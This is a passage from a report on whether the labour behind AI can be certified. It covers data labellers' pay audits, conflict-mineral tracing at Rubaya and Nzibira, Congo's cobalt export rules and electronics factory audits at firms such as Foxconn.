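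Removing names doesn't make people anonymous, though. A manager could easily recognise the only person who worked every Sunday night. And if the auditor finds that worker 4,081 is owed $60, someone has to know who she is to pay her. The auditor could keep the list that matches numbers to names and release only the names of people owed money, ideally for a whole group at once so nobody looks like the one who complained.

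Auditors would also need to check identities and locations to find rented accounts, and the person doing the work is the most likely to lose her income as a result. They could audit pay without those checks, as long as they disclosed that some wages were going to someone else.

### Experts at home in rich countries

AI developers increasingly want answers that only educated people can judge, so platforms now recruit heavily in Europe and North America. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who was about to start a PhD in literature when he saw an advert for the platform Outlier. A label that covered only poor countries, as Fairtrade does for producers, would exclude him.

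A data worker earning $15 an hour has a different kind of problem and would usually need inspection less than a labeller in Nairobi. Chinese companies' workers in Kenya earn as little as $5.42 a shift, which is about 45 cents an hour when the shift lasts 12 hours. A certifier that could afford to inspect only one of these groups should start in Kenya.

But having a degree and living in a rich country protect people less than one might expect. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her employer had looked for biology experts, then given them the same tasks as everyone else. Independent contractors in the survey had a median wage of about $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees, but the contractors had no legal right to a minimum wage, and 56% of them said they weren't paid for training. An auditor can learn little from a high advertised rate when a worker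 spends half the day waiting for a task, so a standard based on the type of contract would protect people better than one based on the country.

Moving these jobs into offices to make them easier to inspect would be a mistake. About a third of the American respondents reported a disability, and many valued working from home. One Google rater had tried going back to a workplace, caught Covid three times and returned to working online.

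## Can minerals be certified from the mine to the chip?

Minerals can't be certified from the mine to the chip in the way that bananas can be certified from the farm to the shop. Smelters mix ore from many mines, so the tantalum in a server can't be traced to any one of them, whereas a data labelling platform can record which account made each label.

Industry schemes track bags of ore as far as the smelter and then audit the smelter. They mainly check whether armed groups profit from the ore, and cover little about what miners earn. At Rubaya, they have struggled to establish even whether armed groups profit.

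### Six metals and who digs them

AI hardware contains dozens of metals. These six matter most here because artisanal miners dig them or Congo produces a lot of them.

| Metal | Main uses in AI hardware | Who mines it |
|---|---|---|
| Tantalum | Capacitors; thin barrier layers inside chips | Artisanal miners in Central Africa dig much of it |
| Tin | Solder that joins parts to circuit boards | Industrial mines and many artisanal ones |
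| Tungsten | Tiny contacts between a chip's transistors and its wiring | Mostly industrial mines in China; some artisanal mines in Rwanda and Congo |
| Gold | Plating on connectors; fine wires in chip packages | Mostly industrial mines; artisanal miners produce roughly a fifth |
| Cobalt | Some backup batteries; thin layers in some advanced chips | Mostly industrial mines in Congo, with an artisanal minority |
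| Copper | Wiring, power cables and cooling equipment | Almost entirely industrial mines |

Conflict-minerals rules cover tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, known as the 3TG metals. Cobalt's link to AI is weaker than tantalum's, because many data-centre batteries contain no cobalt. Phones, laptops and electric cars use far more of it.

### From a tagged bag to the smelter

The main tracking scheme in Central Africa is ITSCI, which covers tin, tantalum and tungsten. ITSCI monitors around 3,000 mines, and more than 23,000 tonnes of ore a year leave the region through it. ITSCI's *Providing Support for Due Diligence to Enable Responsible Trade* describes how it works:

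1. Field staff visit a new mine, estimate how much it can produce and check who controls it. If conditions are acceptable, the mine joins the scheme.
2. ITSCI gives numbered tags to government agents. At the mine, an agent fastens a tag to each bag of ore and records details of the bag.
3. The processor and the exporter record the bags again. ITSCI's data centre compares the records and looks for anomalies, such as a bag that gets heavier on the road.
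4. The exporter obtains official papers. In Congo these rest on a separate government system, in which joint teams inspect mines and documents follow the ore from an approved site to the border, according to IEA's *Traceability Procedures Manual for Tradable Mining Products*.
5. The ore reaches a smelter, which has its own audit under the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body that many electronics companies belong to.

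The tags are valuable because some buyers will only accept a bag that has one. In Congo, ITSCI began keeping tags in lockboxes with several keys, held by different parties, so that no single official could hand them out (ITSCI, 2022).

RMI audits smelters because there are so few. Global Witness found that eight processed most of the coltan that Rwanda exported between 2023 and September 2025. An electronics company can ask its suppliers which smelters they use, then check the ones that may have supplied its metal against RMI's list. A paper from Germany's development ministry, BMZ, concludes that uniform tracking from mine to product is rarely realistic.

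Neither scheme claims to certify the metal, though many of their customers seem to assume it is certified. ITSCI says it is "not a certification programme", and RMI states in its standard that its audits don't establish whether a smelter's material is conflict-free.

### Thirty tonnes from a ten-tonne pit

An agent can put a genuine tag on a bag from the wrong mine, and the records will then be consistent all the way to the smelter. The best defence is a plausibility check, which compares how much a mine can produce with the amount tagged as coming from it. If a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month but 30 tonnes a month carry its tags, at least 20 of those tonnes came from elsewhere.

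If a mine can produce at most *C* tonnes and *T* tonnes carry its tags, at least 1 − *C*/*T* of the tagged ore came from another source. The true share may be higher, because some of the mine's own ore may have left without tags. The result depends heavily on the estimate of *C*. If 30 tonnes are tagged, for example, raising the estimate from 10 tonnes to 20 lowers the minimum share from two thirds to one third. The check also doesn't show where the extra ore came from, which could be a peaceful mine next door or one that a militia controls.

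Global Witness ran this check on seven mines around Nzibira, a trading centre in South Kivu, for the first three months of 2021. Its report *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) compares official tagging records with production estimates from government and industry officials. The last column of the table applies the formula to the report's figures.

| Mine | Ore tagged (kg) | Estimated production (kg) | Minimum share from elsewhere |
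|---|---|---|---|
| Mushangi D8 | 11,307 | 6,852 | 39% |
| Tshosho | 14,862 | 3,810 | 74% |
| Chembeke | 22,825 | 348 | 98% |
| All seven mines | 82,859 | 16,128 | 81% |

Miners, officials and traders told Global Witness that much of the extra ore came from unapproved mines, including some occupied by militias and at least one where children worked (Mongabay, *Scheme to stop conflict minerals fails to end child labor in DRC*, 2022).

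ITSCI (2022) rejected this, saying that about 25 mines around Nzibira supplied tagged ore and Global Witness had counted only seven. Those seven don't account for nearly 67 tonnes of the ore, so the other 18 would need to have produced about 3.7 tonnes each. That is more than the seven's average of 2.3 tonnes but less than the best of them produced, so the explanation is possible. However, the official records list all of the ore under the seven mines. If ITSCI is right about the other 18, its tags still gave the wrong mine for about four-fifths of the ore.

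In a 2016 audit, a consultant from Max Impact, a Congolese organisation working for ITSCI, found that the approved mines around Nzibira couldn't have produced the ore attributed to them. Global Witness says ITSCI left these findings out of its public incident reports, which ITSCI denies.

There is strong evidence that the records at Nzibira were badly wrong. How much of the money reached militias is far less certain, because the evidence comes mostly from interviews. ITSCI pointed out that it had 120 permanent field staff in the region, while Global Witness had relied on 90 interviews. But ITSCI then covered about 2,500 sites, or about 21 per staff member, which weakens the comparison.

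Global Witness also objected that the two trade associations running ITSCI represented the main buyers of the ore. ITSCI answered that it operated at cost and that nobody on its governing committee had a commercial interest. An independent non-profit has run the programme since 1 May 2026.

### Rubaya coltan with Rwandan tags

ITSCI halted tagging at Rubaya in December 2023, a few months before M23 took the mines, so no Rubaya coltan mined since the halt should have carried an ITSCI tag. But four traders interviewed for Global Witness's June 2026 report said that ITSCI members in Rwanda bought their smuggled ore and that the ore was tagged. One said an exporter's staff put the tags on in Kigali. Another said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed.

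ITSCI (2026) replied that Rwandan agents get tags every two weeks, in numbers based on what each mine can plausibly produce. It recorded 184 incidents involving questionable production levels or misused tags in 2025 and rated 44 high risk. It had also suspended four of the exporters that Global Witness named. So the scheme catches some fraud, although often after the ore has gone.

Suspending an exporter has limited effect when it can join another scheme. Global Witness says three suspended companies had joined or were joining a rival scheme, Better Mining, and that traders sold Rubaya coltan to two of them while they were working with Better Mining. Better Mining denies tagging any conflict coltan. Factories that look for a lenient auditor create the same problem.

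The two sides also disagree about how much coltan was smuggled. The UN experts estimate that smugglers took 120 tonnes a month from Rubaya to Rwanda, which would amount to 960 tonnes between May and December 2024. ITSCI finds this implausible because the tagged coltan leaving Rwanda rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before M23 arrived, so the increase understates the total smuggled.

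ITSCI's own figures suggest another reason for caution. In 2025 it traced 2,038 tonnes of Rwandan coltan, while other countries reported importing 3,264 tonnes from Rwanda. More than a third of the trade therefore passed outside ITSCI, and ITSCI's tonnages can't show how much of that was smuggled.

Germany developed a laboratory test that could settle some of these arguments about where ore was mined. The "analytical fingerprint" compares the chemistry of an ore sample with samples from known mines. It wouldn't depend on tags or on the honesty of people at the mine, but it works only before smelting. Rwanda questioned its reliability and has refused to use it, according to an expert who spoke to Global Witness. The ordinary tests that exporters commission can also give a clue to an ore's origin. Global Witness saw one sample with a tantalum grade of over 41%, far above what is typical of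 Rwandan ore.

### Why eight smelters passed

RMI's auditors assessed the eight smelters in 2024 and 2025 and passed all of them. Global Witness says at least four had probably processed coltan linked to the war. Two of the audit reports indicated that the smelter bought nothing from high-risk areas, although trade data showed purchases from Rwanda.

The auditors may have done their work properly and still missed the problem, because each one sees only part of a mine's sales. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce 10 tonnes a month and three smelters each buy 9 tonnes a month with its tags. Each smelter's auditor compares 9 tonnes with 10 and finds nothing wrong. Together, the smelters have bought 27 tonnes, so at least 17 came from elsewhere, but nobody adds up the figures. An independent body with access to every smelter's purchases could add them up without showing any smelter what its rivals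 buy.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) defends the audits. RMI says its assessors review hundreds or thousands of transactions at a smelter, while Global Witness relied on isolated shipping records that can't show where or when the ore was mined. RMI also told Global Witness that at least one shipment had sat in a warehouse for more than a year. These are fair criticisms of any claim about a particular shipment, but they don't answer the objection that each audit covers only one smelter's purchases. RMI says it is discussing how to add broader trade data to its work.

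Companies further along the chain rely heavily on these audits. Samsung told Global Witness that it had no concerns about one of the smelters and cited its RMI audit. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major electronic firms allegedly sourcing conflict coltan* (2026), Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft hadn't replied when the report came out. Amazon (2026) published a response in July. The European Union recognised RMI's audits in 2025 under its conflict-minerals regulation, which covers importers of the ores and metals but not importers of finished servers.

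### Rubaya in 2026

M23 still controls the mines. Part of the site collapsed on 28 January. Local groups counted at least 300 dead and about 100 missing, according to Le Soft International's *Plus de 300 morts à Rubaya* (2026), though other death counts are nearer 200. A second collapse in March killed at least 200 more people.

*Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo* (Boechat, 2026) summarises an Amnesty International report from September. Amnesty interviewed 26 people about Rubaya and a gold mine in South Kivu and documented the deaths of 18 artisanal miners, ten of whom were allegedly beaten to death. A Congolese women's organisation counted at least twelve more young miners who died in unsafe diggings between May and September (allAfrica, *L'ONG CFDD-RDC alerte sur des violations des droits humains*, 2026).

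The UN estimates that M23 has earned about $800,000 a month from coltan since May 2024. In February 2026 pro-government fighters launched an offensive towards Rubaya, and IPIS's *Shifting frontlines in 2026* records that they took several villages for a time. The United States has targeted buyers of smuggled minerals, sanctioning a mineral trader in Hong Kong in 2025 and, according to Miningmx's *US sanctions Rwanda refinery over Congo gold* (2026), a gold refinery in Kigali in June 2026.

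Keeping M23's coltan out of servers would cut the group's income, but it wouldn't by itself make the pits safer. The landslides would have killed just as many people in equally unstable pits with no armed group present. A scheme that checks only for armed groups could approve such a mine.

### Schemes that ask about wages

ITSCI's incident reports indicate what it looks for. Of the 1,325 incidents it recorded in 2021, 876 concerned tags, tonnages and other chain-of-custody problems, 120 concerned armed groups, and only 38 concerned child labour. ITSCI says it would like to extend its work into health and safety, and it doesn't require anyone to pay miners a set amount.

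A few other schemes do cover labour.

| Scheme | Where it applies | What it asks about labour | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairtrade gold | Organisations of artisanal miners | Safety equipment, no child labour, a minimum price and a Premium | Under 1% of the world's gold, even together with Fairmined |
| Fairmined gold | Organisations of artisanal miners | Similar, with a larger premium | See above |
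| Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA) | Mainly industrial mines of any metal | Pay, hours, safety, complaints and the right to join a union | A small number of large mines |
| Copper Mark | Industrial copper mines, smelters and refineries | Basic labour rights and safety, among many other topics | A substantial share of the world's copper |

The Fairtrade and Fairmined gold labels are the most similar to the coffee label. Both guarantee miners' organisations at least 95% of the international gold price, plus a premium that has long been $2,000 a kilo for Fairtrade and $4,000 for Fairmined, which is run by the Colombia-based Alliance for Responsible Mining. At June 2026 prices of about $4,100 an ounce, a kilo of gold cost roughly $132,000, so the Fairtrade premium would add only 1.5%. The guaranteed price probably matters more than the premium to a miner whose usual buyer pays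 much less than 95% of the international price.

Certified artisanal gold goes mostly into jewellery, because jewellers can use the gold's origin to help sell a ring. A chip maker buys gold as wire or plating chemicals from suppliers who use many refineries, so it would probably have to buy Fairtrade gold under mass balance, which allows certified gold to be mixed with uncertified gold.

IRMA is the most demanding of the four on labour. Mining companies share its governance equally with unions, affected communities, campaign groups, investors and companies that buy metals. An outside auditor visits the mine, interviews workers and residents, and scores the mine against several hundred requirements, and IRMA publishes the report. The lowest of its several levels means little more than that a mine has completed the audit and had the results published, so a buyer needs to check the mine's score.

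This model avoids some of the weaknesses of confidential factory audits. But it suits a large company with a payroll, a fenced site and managers who can answer questions, none of which Rubaya's miners have.

### Cobalt's changing rules

Artisanal cobalt comes mainly from around Kolwezi, in southern Congo, more than a thousand kilometres from the fighting at Rubaya. The main dangers around Kolwezi are collapsing tunnels, child labour and traders who underpay, so a scheme that checked only for armed groups would miss most of the harm.

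Site standards for artisanal cobalt rely on fencing off the mine. At Mutoshi, near Kolwezi, a mining company, a commodity trader and a charity began a trial in 2018 in which registered adults worked open pits with helmets and boots while guards kept children out. Conditions were much safer than in the hand-dug tunnels nearby, but the improvement lasted only until the companies left, when the trial ended during the pandemic in 2020. Entreprise Générale du Cobalt, a Congolese state company, holds the legal monopoly on buying artisanal cobalt and announced its first 1,000 tonnes of traceable ore in November 2025.

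Since then the government has repeatedly changed its export rules. Congo has capped cobalt exports at 96,600 tonnes a year, and *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* (Ncube, 2026) links this limit to a shift towards copper. The country exported 41,100 tonnes in the first half of 2026, about 85% of half the yearly cap, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). The regulator took back the export rights that companies hadn't used by the end of June and gave them to a state-controlled entity, according to Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026). An order of 29 June also banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, to force companies to process more ore in Congo.

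On 30 November 2026, Congo, which supplies about 75% of the world's cobalt, suspended all cobalt exports until further notice. The ban covers both industrial and artisanal mines (Associated Press, *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries*, 2026). The regulator wants to raise prices, which fell through the year as demand weakened and stocks built up.

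The ban makes no exception for mines with good conditions. A company with storage space and a bank loan can hold its cobalt until exports resume, but an artisanal miner needs money for food this week and will probably have to sell to any trader still buying, at whatever price the trader offers. If the ban succeeds in raising the world price, miners may benefit later. The ban is only days old, so nobody has measured its effect on them yet.

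Artisanal and industrial cobalt mining are also hard to separate. In August 2026, armed men in uniform and groups of miners occupied part of Eurasian Resources Group's Metalkol site near Kolwezi and were still there in September, according to Miningmx's *Illegal miners return to Eurasian Resources’ Congo cobalt site* (2026). An auditor who inspected only the company's own staff could find good contracts and safety records but miss the miners working nearby.

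### When buyers left Congo

All these schemes owe a lot to Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010. It requires companies listed in the United States to find out whether the 3TG metals in their products come from Congo or its neighbours. If they might, the company must investigate further and report what it did. The law doesn't forbid buying Congolese minerals, but in 2011 most mines in the Kivus had no working tagging system, and many buyers found it easier to leave than to investigate.

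Congo's president made matters worse by banning artisanal mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Hundreds of thousands of people depended on the mines, and many lost most of their cash income.

Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, studied how the policy affected infant deaths. They used a 2013–14 national survey in which mothers reported their children's births and deaths, and compared the change in infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with the change elsewhere. By their most cautious estimate, deaths in the first year of life near those mines rose from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births, an increase of 143%. They also found signs that mothers there were using less health care, which fits the loss of income.

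*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) compared territories in eastern Congo with different numbers of mines, before and after the law, and followed them to 2015. In a territory with the average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%, compared with the averages before the law.

A law meant to weaken armed groups could plausibly have this effect. A group that taxes a tin mine every week has a reason to keep the miners working. If the tin stops selling, the group can instead rob villages or fight for a gold mine. Gold is much easier to smuggle because a pocketful is worth more than a truckload of some ores.

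Neither study was a randomized experiment. The president's ban overlapped with the early effects of the law, and M23's first rebellion, in 2012 and 2013, hit parts of the same region. The comparisons with other areas help, but they can't rule out that mining areas would have suffered more anyway. The size of the rise in infant deaths is especially uncertain, because there were few infant deaths in the surveyed mining villages and a small change in the data could change the estimate a lot. Still, two teams using different data both found harm, and the loss of income explains it well.

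The law's defenders reply that the president's ban and companies' overreaction caused the harm, not the duty to report. They also cite surveys by IPIS, a Belgian research group. By the middle of the decade, after tagging had spread, these surveys found soldiers and rebels interfering at far fewer tin, tantalum and tungsten mines than gold mines. Before the law, few electronics companies could have named a single smelter in their supply chains, and without it Global Witness would have had much less data.

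The failure to prepare a tracing system first probably did more damage than the reporting rule itself. But armed groups moving to gold may explain some of the difference between gold and the other metals. In October 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal policy for Congress, found no evidence that the reporting rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, but found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around informal gold mines. Its reviews of companies' filings have also found, year after year, that many companies can't determine where their minerals came from. Apple and some others stopped naming their smelters in their 2024 filings, which makes those reports harder for outsiders to check.

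The same argument has started again over Rwanda. Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they have directly checked the ore's origin and grade before export. ITSCI calls this "blanket disengagement" and warns that it would hurt legitimate miners. That description is a little unfair given Global Witness's exception, but few buyers would pay for such checks, so many would probably just leave. Experience after 2010 suggests Rwanda's own miners would then lose income quickly. But continuing to buy helps fund M23, because traders pay it $4 on every kilo they bring out. Using the analytical fingerprint at Rwanda's exporters would ease this dilemma, since buyers could refuse the smuggled ore and keep buying the rest.

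### Where an auditor could go

Even if Fairtrade wrote standards for coltan, tin and cobalt, it could not certify mines in much of eastern Congo, not just Rubaya, because a first certificate requires a visit. FLOCERT relies on British travel warnings, and Britain has long advised against travel to both Kivu provinces. The table compares the areas this would exclude with those where ITSCI was working in August 2026.

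| Area | ITSCI's status | Could a first Fairtrade visit take place? |
|---|---|---|
| Masisi, including Rubaya | Suspended; M23 in control | No |
| Lubero | Suspended; several armed groups present | No |
| Kabare, Kalehe, Idjwi, Mwenga, Uvira and Walungu, in South Kivu | Suspended | No |
| Walikale and Shabunda | Working, except at mines near the border with Masisi | Probably not, because of the travel warnings |
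| Kolwezi | Not covered, since ITSCI doesn't handle cobalt | Probably, though not at every site |
| Rwanda | Working | Probably, at most mines |

In Rwanda an auditor could visit a mine, interview the miners and find decent conditions, but would still need a plausibility check to show that the exporter's ore came from there. In Walikale and Shabunda the visit itself is difficult, because an auditor would need a security escort and might learn little in a day. ITSCI can work there because it employs local people who know the roads and the armed groups. Eastern Congo is also going through its worst Ebola outbreak, with confirmed cases in both Kivus, which makes visits even harder.

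Fairtrade could let trained local monitors make the first visit. That might make it possible to inspect mines in Walikale and Shabunda, provided someone rechecked a sample of the monitors' work, since they are easier to bribe or threaten than an outsider who leaves the next day. It wouldn't help at Rubaya, where a monitor who reported honestly on M23 would be risking their life.

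## What do audits of electronics factories verify?

Many of the factories that turn metal into servers have had social audits for years, covering working hours, safety and the fees that migrants pay for their jobs. These factories are easier to audit than the earlier stages of the supply chain, up to the smelter, because they have fences, payrolls and dormitories, and no militias taxing them. But audit results mostly stay with the factory and its customers, and a factory can pass even when a good share of its workers exceed the legal limit on hours.

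### Who builds a server

Most companies that design AI chips don't manufacture them, and most of those that sell AI servers leave much of the assembly to contractors.

| Stage | Where much of it happens | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Making processors and memory | Taiwan and South Korea | Local engineers and technicians; in Taiwan, many Filipino migrants too |
| Packaging and testing chips | Taiwan, Malaysia and China | Local workers; in Malaysia, also migrants from countries such as Nepal and Bangladesh |
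| Making circuit boards, capacitors and cables | China and, increasingly, South-East Asia | Migrants from the Chinese countryside, agency workers and students on placements |
| Assembling and testing servers | Taiwan, Mexico, China and the United States | Local workers in Mexican cities such as Ciudad Juárez; local and migrant workers in Taiwan |

The largest assembler is Foxconn, a Taiwanese company best known for making iPhones. It now aims to build half of the world's AI servers, according to *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026).

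Migrants in Taiwan usually get their jobs through brokers, and many borrow money to pay the brokers. Bengtsen (2025) writes in *Speed Up!*, a collection of factory cases, that the risk of debt bondage is the norm in Taiwanese manufacturing. A worker who owes several months' wages can't easily quit or complain. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), the news site Rest of World spoke to more than 20 Filipino chip workers and industry experts about the brokers' power and reported that Filipinos staffed some production lines almost entirely.

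In a second Rest of World article, from June 2025, a Filipino man who tests AI servers used by Elon Musk's company xAI said his salary was lower than he had expected and that he lost bonuses over minor productivity issues. In the same article, summarised by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a woman who made chip components for Nvidia, Apple and others described 12-hour shifts and said her employer had forced her to resign after she complained. Super Micro Computer, a server maker that came up in the interviews, said it complied with local and international labour law. A dozen or so interviews can't show how common such treatment is, but they suggest what an auditor should ask about.

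Researchers for KnowTheChain, which ranks companies on their efforts against forced labour, interviewed 29 migrant workers from 16 sites in Taiwan. Computing's *Tech industry is failing to root out forced labour in supply chains* also describes their case study of a plastics factory in Malaysia that supplied two of the ranked companies. Bangladeshi workers there said they had not been paid for up to six months. Small suppliers like this one are far down the supply chain from the server brands, which are less likely to audit them.

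### The electronics industry's own audit

The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) is an association of electronics companies and other manufacturers that share a code of conduct and an audit. Membership alone reveals little about a company's factories, because the lowest of the four membership levels only requires a company to support the RBA's mission. Regular members must accept audits and fix the most serious breaches, and full members must also publish some data on corporate responsibility.

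The audit covers 33 topics, of which seven concern labour and eight concern health and safety. The rest deal with the environment, business ethics and management. According to the Responsible Business Alliance's *Profile* of the audit, it works like this:

1. The factory books the audit, up to nine months ahead, and fills in a questionnaire about its own risks.
2. The RBA chooses an auditing firm from its approved list, based on quality, availability and cost. The factory usually pays, though a customer can.
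3. The auditors meet the managers three to ten days before the visit and agree on an agenda.
4. On site, they inspect the buildings, including dormitories, and check up to two years of pay records. They interview workers in private, for about 10 minutes each or 20 minutes in a group.
5. A separate team reviews the findings. The report is valid for two years.

The second step stops factories from choosing a lenient audit firm. But unlike the researchers in Gujarat, the RBA doesn't assign firms at random, and its reviewers mostly check the report rather than the factory.

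The interviews seem too short to uncover the most important problems. A migrant who has promised her broker to say nothing about fees is unlikely to tell a stranger about them in a 10-minute interview in a room the factory provided. The sample does at least include agency workers, so an auditor should meet them even when another company pays their wages.

Two exemptions could matter for AI hardware. A site can ask for a narrower audit if it has more than 40,000 production workers or if a customer wants to keep some areas secret, as would be likely for a line assembling an unreleased server. Auditors still interview workers from the secret areas, but they don't see where those people work.

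### What counts as a pass on hours

The code limits the working week to 60 hours or the legal maximum, whichever is lower, and requires at least one day off in seven. A busy season doesn't count as an emergency. But the grade depends on how many of the sampled workers exceed the limit, as this table from the Responsible Business Alliance's *Criterion* on working hours shows.

| Hours per week | Up to 1% of sample | 1–5% | 5–15% | 15–40% | Over 40% |
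|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 84 | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority |
| 72–84 | Conformance | Minor | Major | Priority | Priority |
| 60–72 | Conformance | Opportunity for improvement | Minor | Major | Priority |
| Over the legal limit, up to 60 | Conformance | Opportunity for improvement | Minor | Minor | Major |

"Priority" is the worst grade for a breach. A factory with a minor breach must plan a correction but still passes on that topic. So if 15 of 100 sampled workers work 70 hours a week, the factory passes on working hours. In China, where the law allows about 49 hours a week with overtime, it would also pass if 40 of the 100 worked 58 hours.

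In September 2026, the RBA became stricter about long runs of days without rest, but dropped a general rule that treated illegal working hours as a major breach.

Some tolerance is reasonable, since a factory shouldn't fail an audit over one employee's bad week, but a tolerance of forty per cent of the sample is hard to justify on those grounds. A buyer would be mistaken to assume that a factory that passed is complying with the law.

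The whole audit is scored out of 200, with points for waste management and wages going into the same total. The Responsible Business Alliance's own pages give different requirements for a platinum award. The *Profile* sets the threshold at 180, while the *Scheme* requires 200 and a follow-up audit showing that the factory has fixed every problem.

### Recruitment fees

The RBA's code is stricter about fees than the law in some countries. Under the code, workers shouldn't pay any recruitment fees, and anyone who has paid must get the money back. Taiwan lets brokers charge a migrant worker up to NT$1,800 a month in her first year, NT$1,700 in her second and NT$1,500 in her third, a total of NT$60,000 (roughly $1,900) over three years.

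The Responsible Business Alliance's *Criterion* on forced labour treats an unpaid debt of this kind as a priority breach if the fee exceeds one and a half months' basic wage, even if only one worker is affected. Suppose a factory pays a basic wage of $900 a month and an auditor finds that 200 migrants each paid $2,000 for their jobs. The factory would owe them $400,000 in total and would have 90 days to pay once the RBA approved its plan. It would only have to try to contact former workers who left in the past six months.

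According to the Responsible Business Alliance's *RBA 2021 Annual Report*, the alliance's labour programme and members had helped workers recover more than $61 million in fees they had paid by the end of 2021. The figure doesn't show how much workers had paid in total, and recovery depends on someone discovering the fee.

### What the public can see

Almost none of this is public. Auditors promise confidentiality, and a report goes to the factory and to customers linked to it in the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) database. The report isn't released until the audit fees are paid, according to the RBA's *How to Download the VAP Full Report*.

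Foxconn had completed 85 RBA audits at 65 sites by the end of 2025, according to *Foxconn expands RBA audits as AI server demand drives global factory growth* (Tu, 2026). Those totals don't show how many workers exceeded 60 hours a week, or how the sites that build AI servers compared with the others. A large customer can ask Foxconn for the audit reports, but the workers can't check whether the auditors recorded their statements.

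### A label for buyers and a monitor for workers

TCO Certified is the closest thing in electronics to the FAIRTRADE Mark. A Swedish organisation owned by a confederation of trade unions runs the scheme, which labels individual models of products such as monitors and laptops. Its requirements cover energy use, chemicals, repair and working conditions. To check working conditions, it relies heavily on audits of final assembly factories, and it accepts RBA audits as evidence. The label therefore adds pressure on the brand to correct problems, but it can't reveal much that the RBA's auditors missed.

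Electronics Watch works differently. Public bodies such as universities and city councils join it and write labour conditions into their contracts for computers. Local groups that workers already trust then gather evidence about the factories, often over months or years.

Electronics Watch's *Seeds of change for migrant workers in Taiwan’s semiconductor plants* (2026) shows how hard it can be to monitor a chip plant. Its partner, the Serve the People Association, failed at four plants before it succeeded at one, which Electronics Watch calls Factory A. It succeeded there because it already knew some of the migrant workers from helping them with their problems. Migrants fear being sent home, so they rarely talk to organisations they don't know, and that would include an RBA auditor with 10 minutes per interview.

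| | RBA audit | TCO Certified | Electronics Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A factory | A product model, and the factory that assembles it | Factories that supply public buyers |
| Main source of evidence | Records, a site visit and short interviews | Audits by others, and product tests | Workers' accounts, gathered by local groups |
| Who pays | Usually the factory | The brand | Public buyers, through membership fees |
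| What the public sees | Very little about individual factories | A list of certified products | Some findings, sometimes without the factory's name |
| Servers | Yes, if the factory is audited | Yes, though most certified products are office equipment | Yes, if a member buys them on its terms |
| AI accelerators | Chip and packaging plants can be audited | No category of their own | Possible at a chip plant such as Factory A |

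An accelerator is the processor that does most of an AI model's calculations. All three schemes could reach some of the people who build AI servers, but none certifies that everyone who worked on a given server had decent conditions. Electronics Watch probably learns the most about the plants it reaches, but it reaches far fewer than the RBA.

### Foxconn in 2012

The best-known factory investigation in electronics followed a series of suicides at Foxconn in 2010 and reports of long hours and dangerous work. Apple joined the Fair Labor Association, an American monitoring group that companies help to fund, and asked it to inspect three Foxconn plants in China with about 178,000 workers.

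The association surveyed about 35,500 of the workers anonymously, a far larger sample than an ordinary audit takes. Its March 2012 report listed at least 50 breaches of Chinese law or the association's code. In busy periods, the average working week was longer than 60 hours, and some workers went more than seven days without a day off. About 64% said their pay didn't cover their basic needs, and 43% had experienced or witnessed an accident.

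Foxconn agreed to 360 changes. The most ambitious was to cut working hours to the legal limit of about 49 a week by July 2013 without reducing anyone's income. By August 2012, it had completed 284 of the changes, many ahead of schedule. When the Fair Labor Association last checked, in December 2013, nearly all were done and weeks above 60 hours had largely stopped. But more than half of the workers had exceeded the legal overtime limit between March and October that year.

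The survey helps explain why the limit on hours was the hardest promise to keep. About a third of workers wanted longer hours because they needed the money, while fewer than a fifth thought they worked too much. Suppose a worker earns $2 an hour for 40 hours and $3 an hour for overtime. A 60-hour week pays $140, and a 49-hour week pays $107. To keep her income at $140 in the shorter week, Foxconn would have to raise her basic wage by 31%, to $2.62. An auditor who enforces the limit without looking at the wage may lower her income and give her a good reason to hide her overtime from the next audit.

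### Hours and pay at Foxconn now

Recent evidence comes mainly from Foxconn's iPhone plant in Zhengzhou, so it is only a rough guide to the company's server factories. China Labor Watch's *Apple’s Dependence on China in Its Supply Chain* (2025) estimates that the plant employed 150,000 to 200,000 people at its 2025 peak. More than half were dispatch workers, whom an agency employs and sends to the factory, although the legal cap on such workers is a tenth. A later summary by China Labor Watch (2026) put pay at $1.70 to $3.52 an hour.

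The group, which campaigns for Chinese workers, sent in undercover investigators and conducted more than 100 interviews over six months. The Financial Times then interviewed a dozen workers outside the gates and some employees of labour agencies. The Irish Times' *Inside China's gigantic iPhone factory* (2025) reports long hours, discrimination and delayed pay, and that the interviewees repeated some of the group's claims but not all. Many interviewees also said conditions there compared favourably with other work. Apple said it had begun an investigation at the plant.

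Thirteen years after Apple called in the Fair Labor Association, investigators still found long hours at a Foxconn plant. This suggests that the improvements at the three plants inspected in 2012 didn't spread to the whole company. It doesn't prove that they failed to last, because this plant wasn't one of those three.

### Fairphone's bonus

The RBA's code requires employers to pay what the law demands, which may be less than a living wage. It does even less for workers who want a share of the profits from the AI boom. *You Know These AI Chips That Are Making Billions of Dollars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about a dozen workers at the memory maker Micron went on strike over pay and bonuses in October 2026, the first strike in the history of Taiwan's chip industry. Micron had just reported an annual profit of nearly $85 billion, but an auditor could still have found that it paid its workers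 everything the law required.
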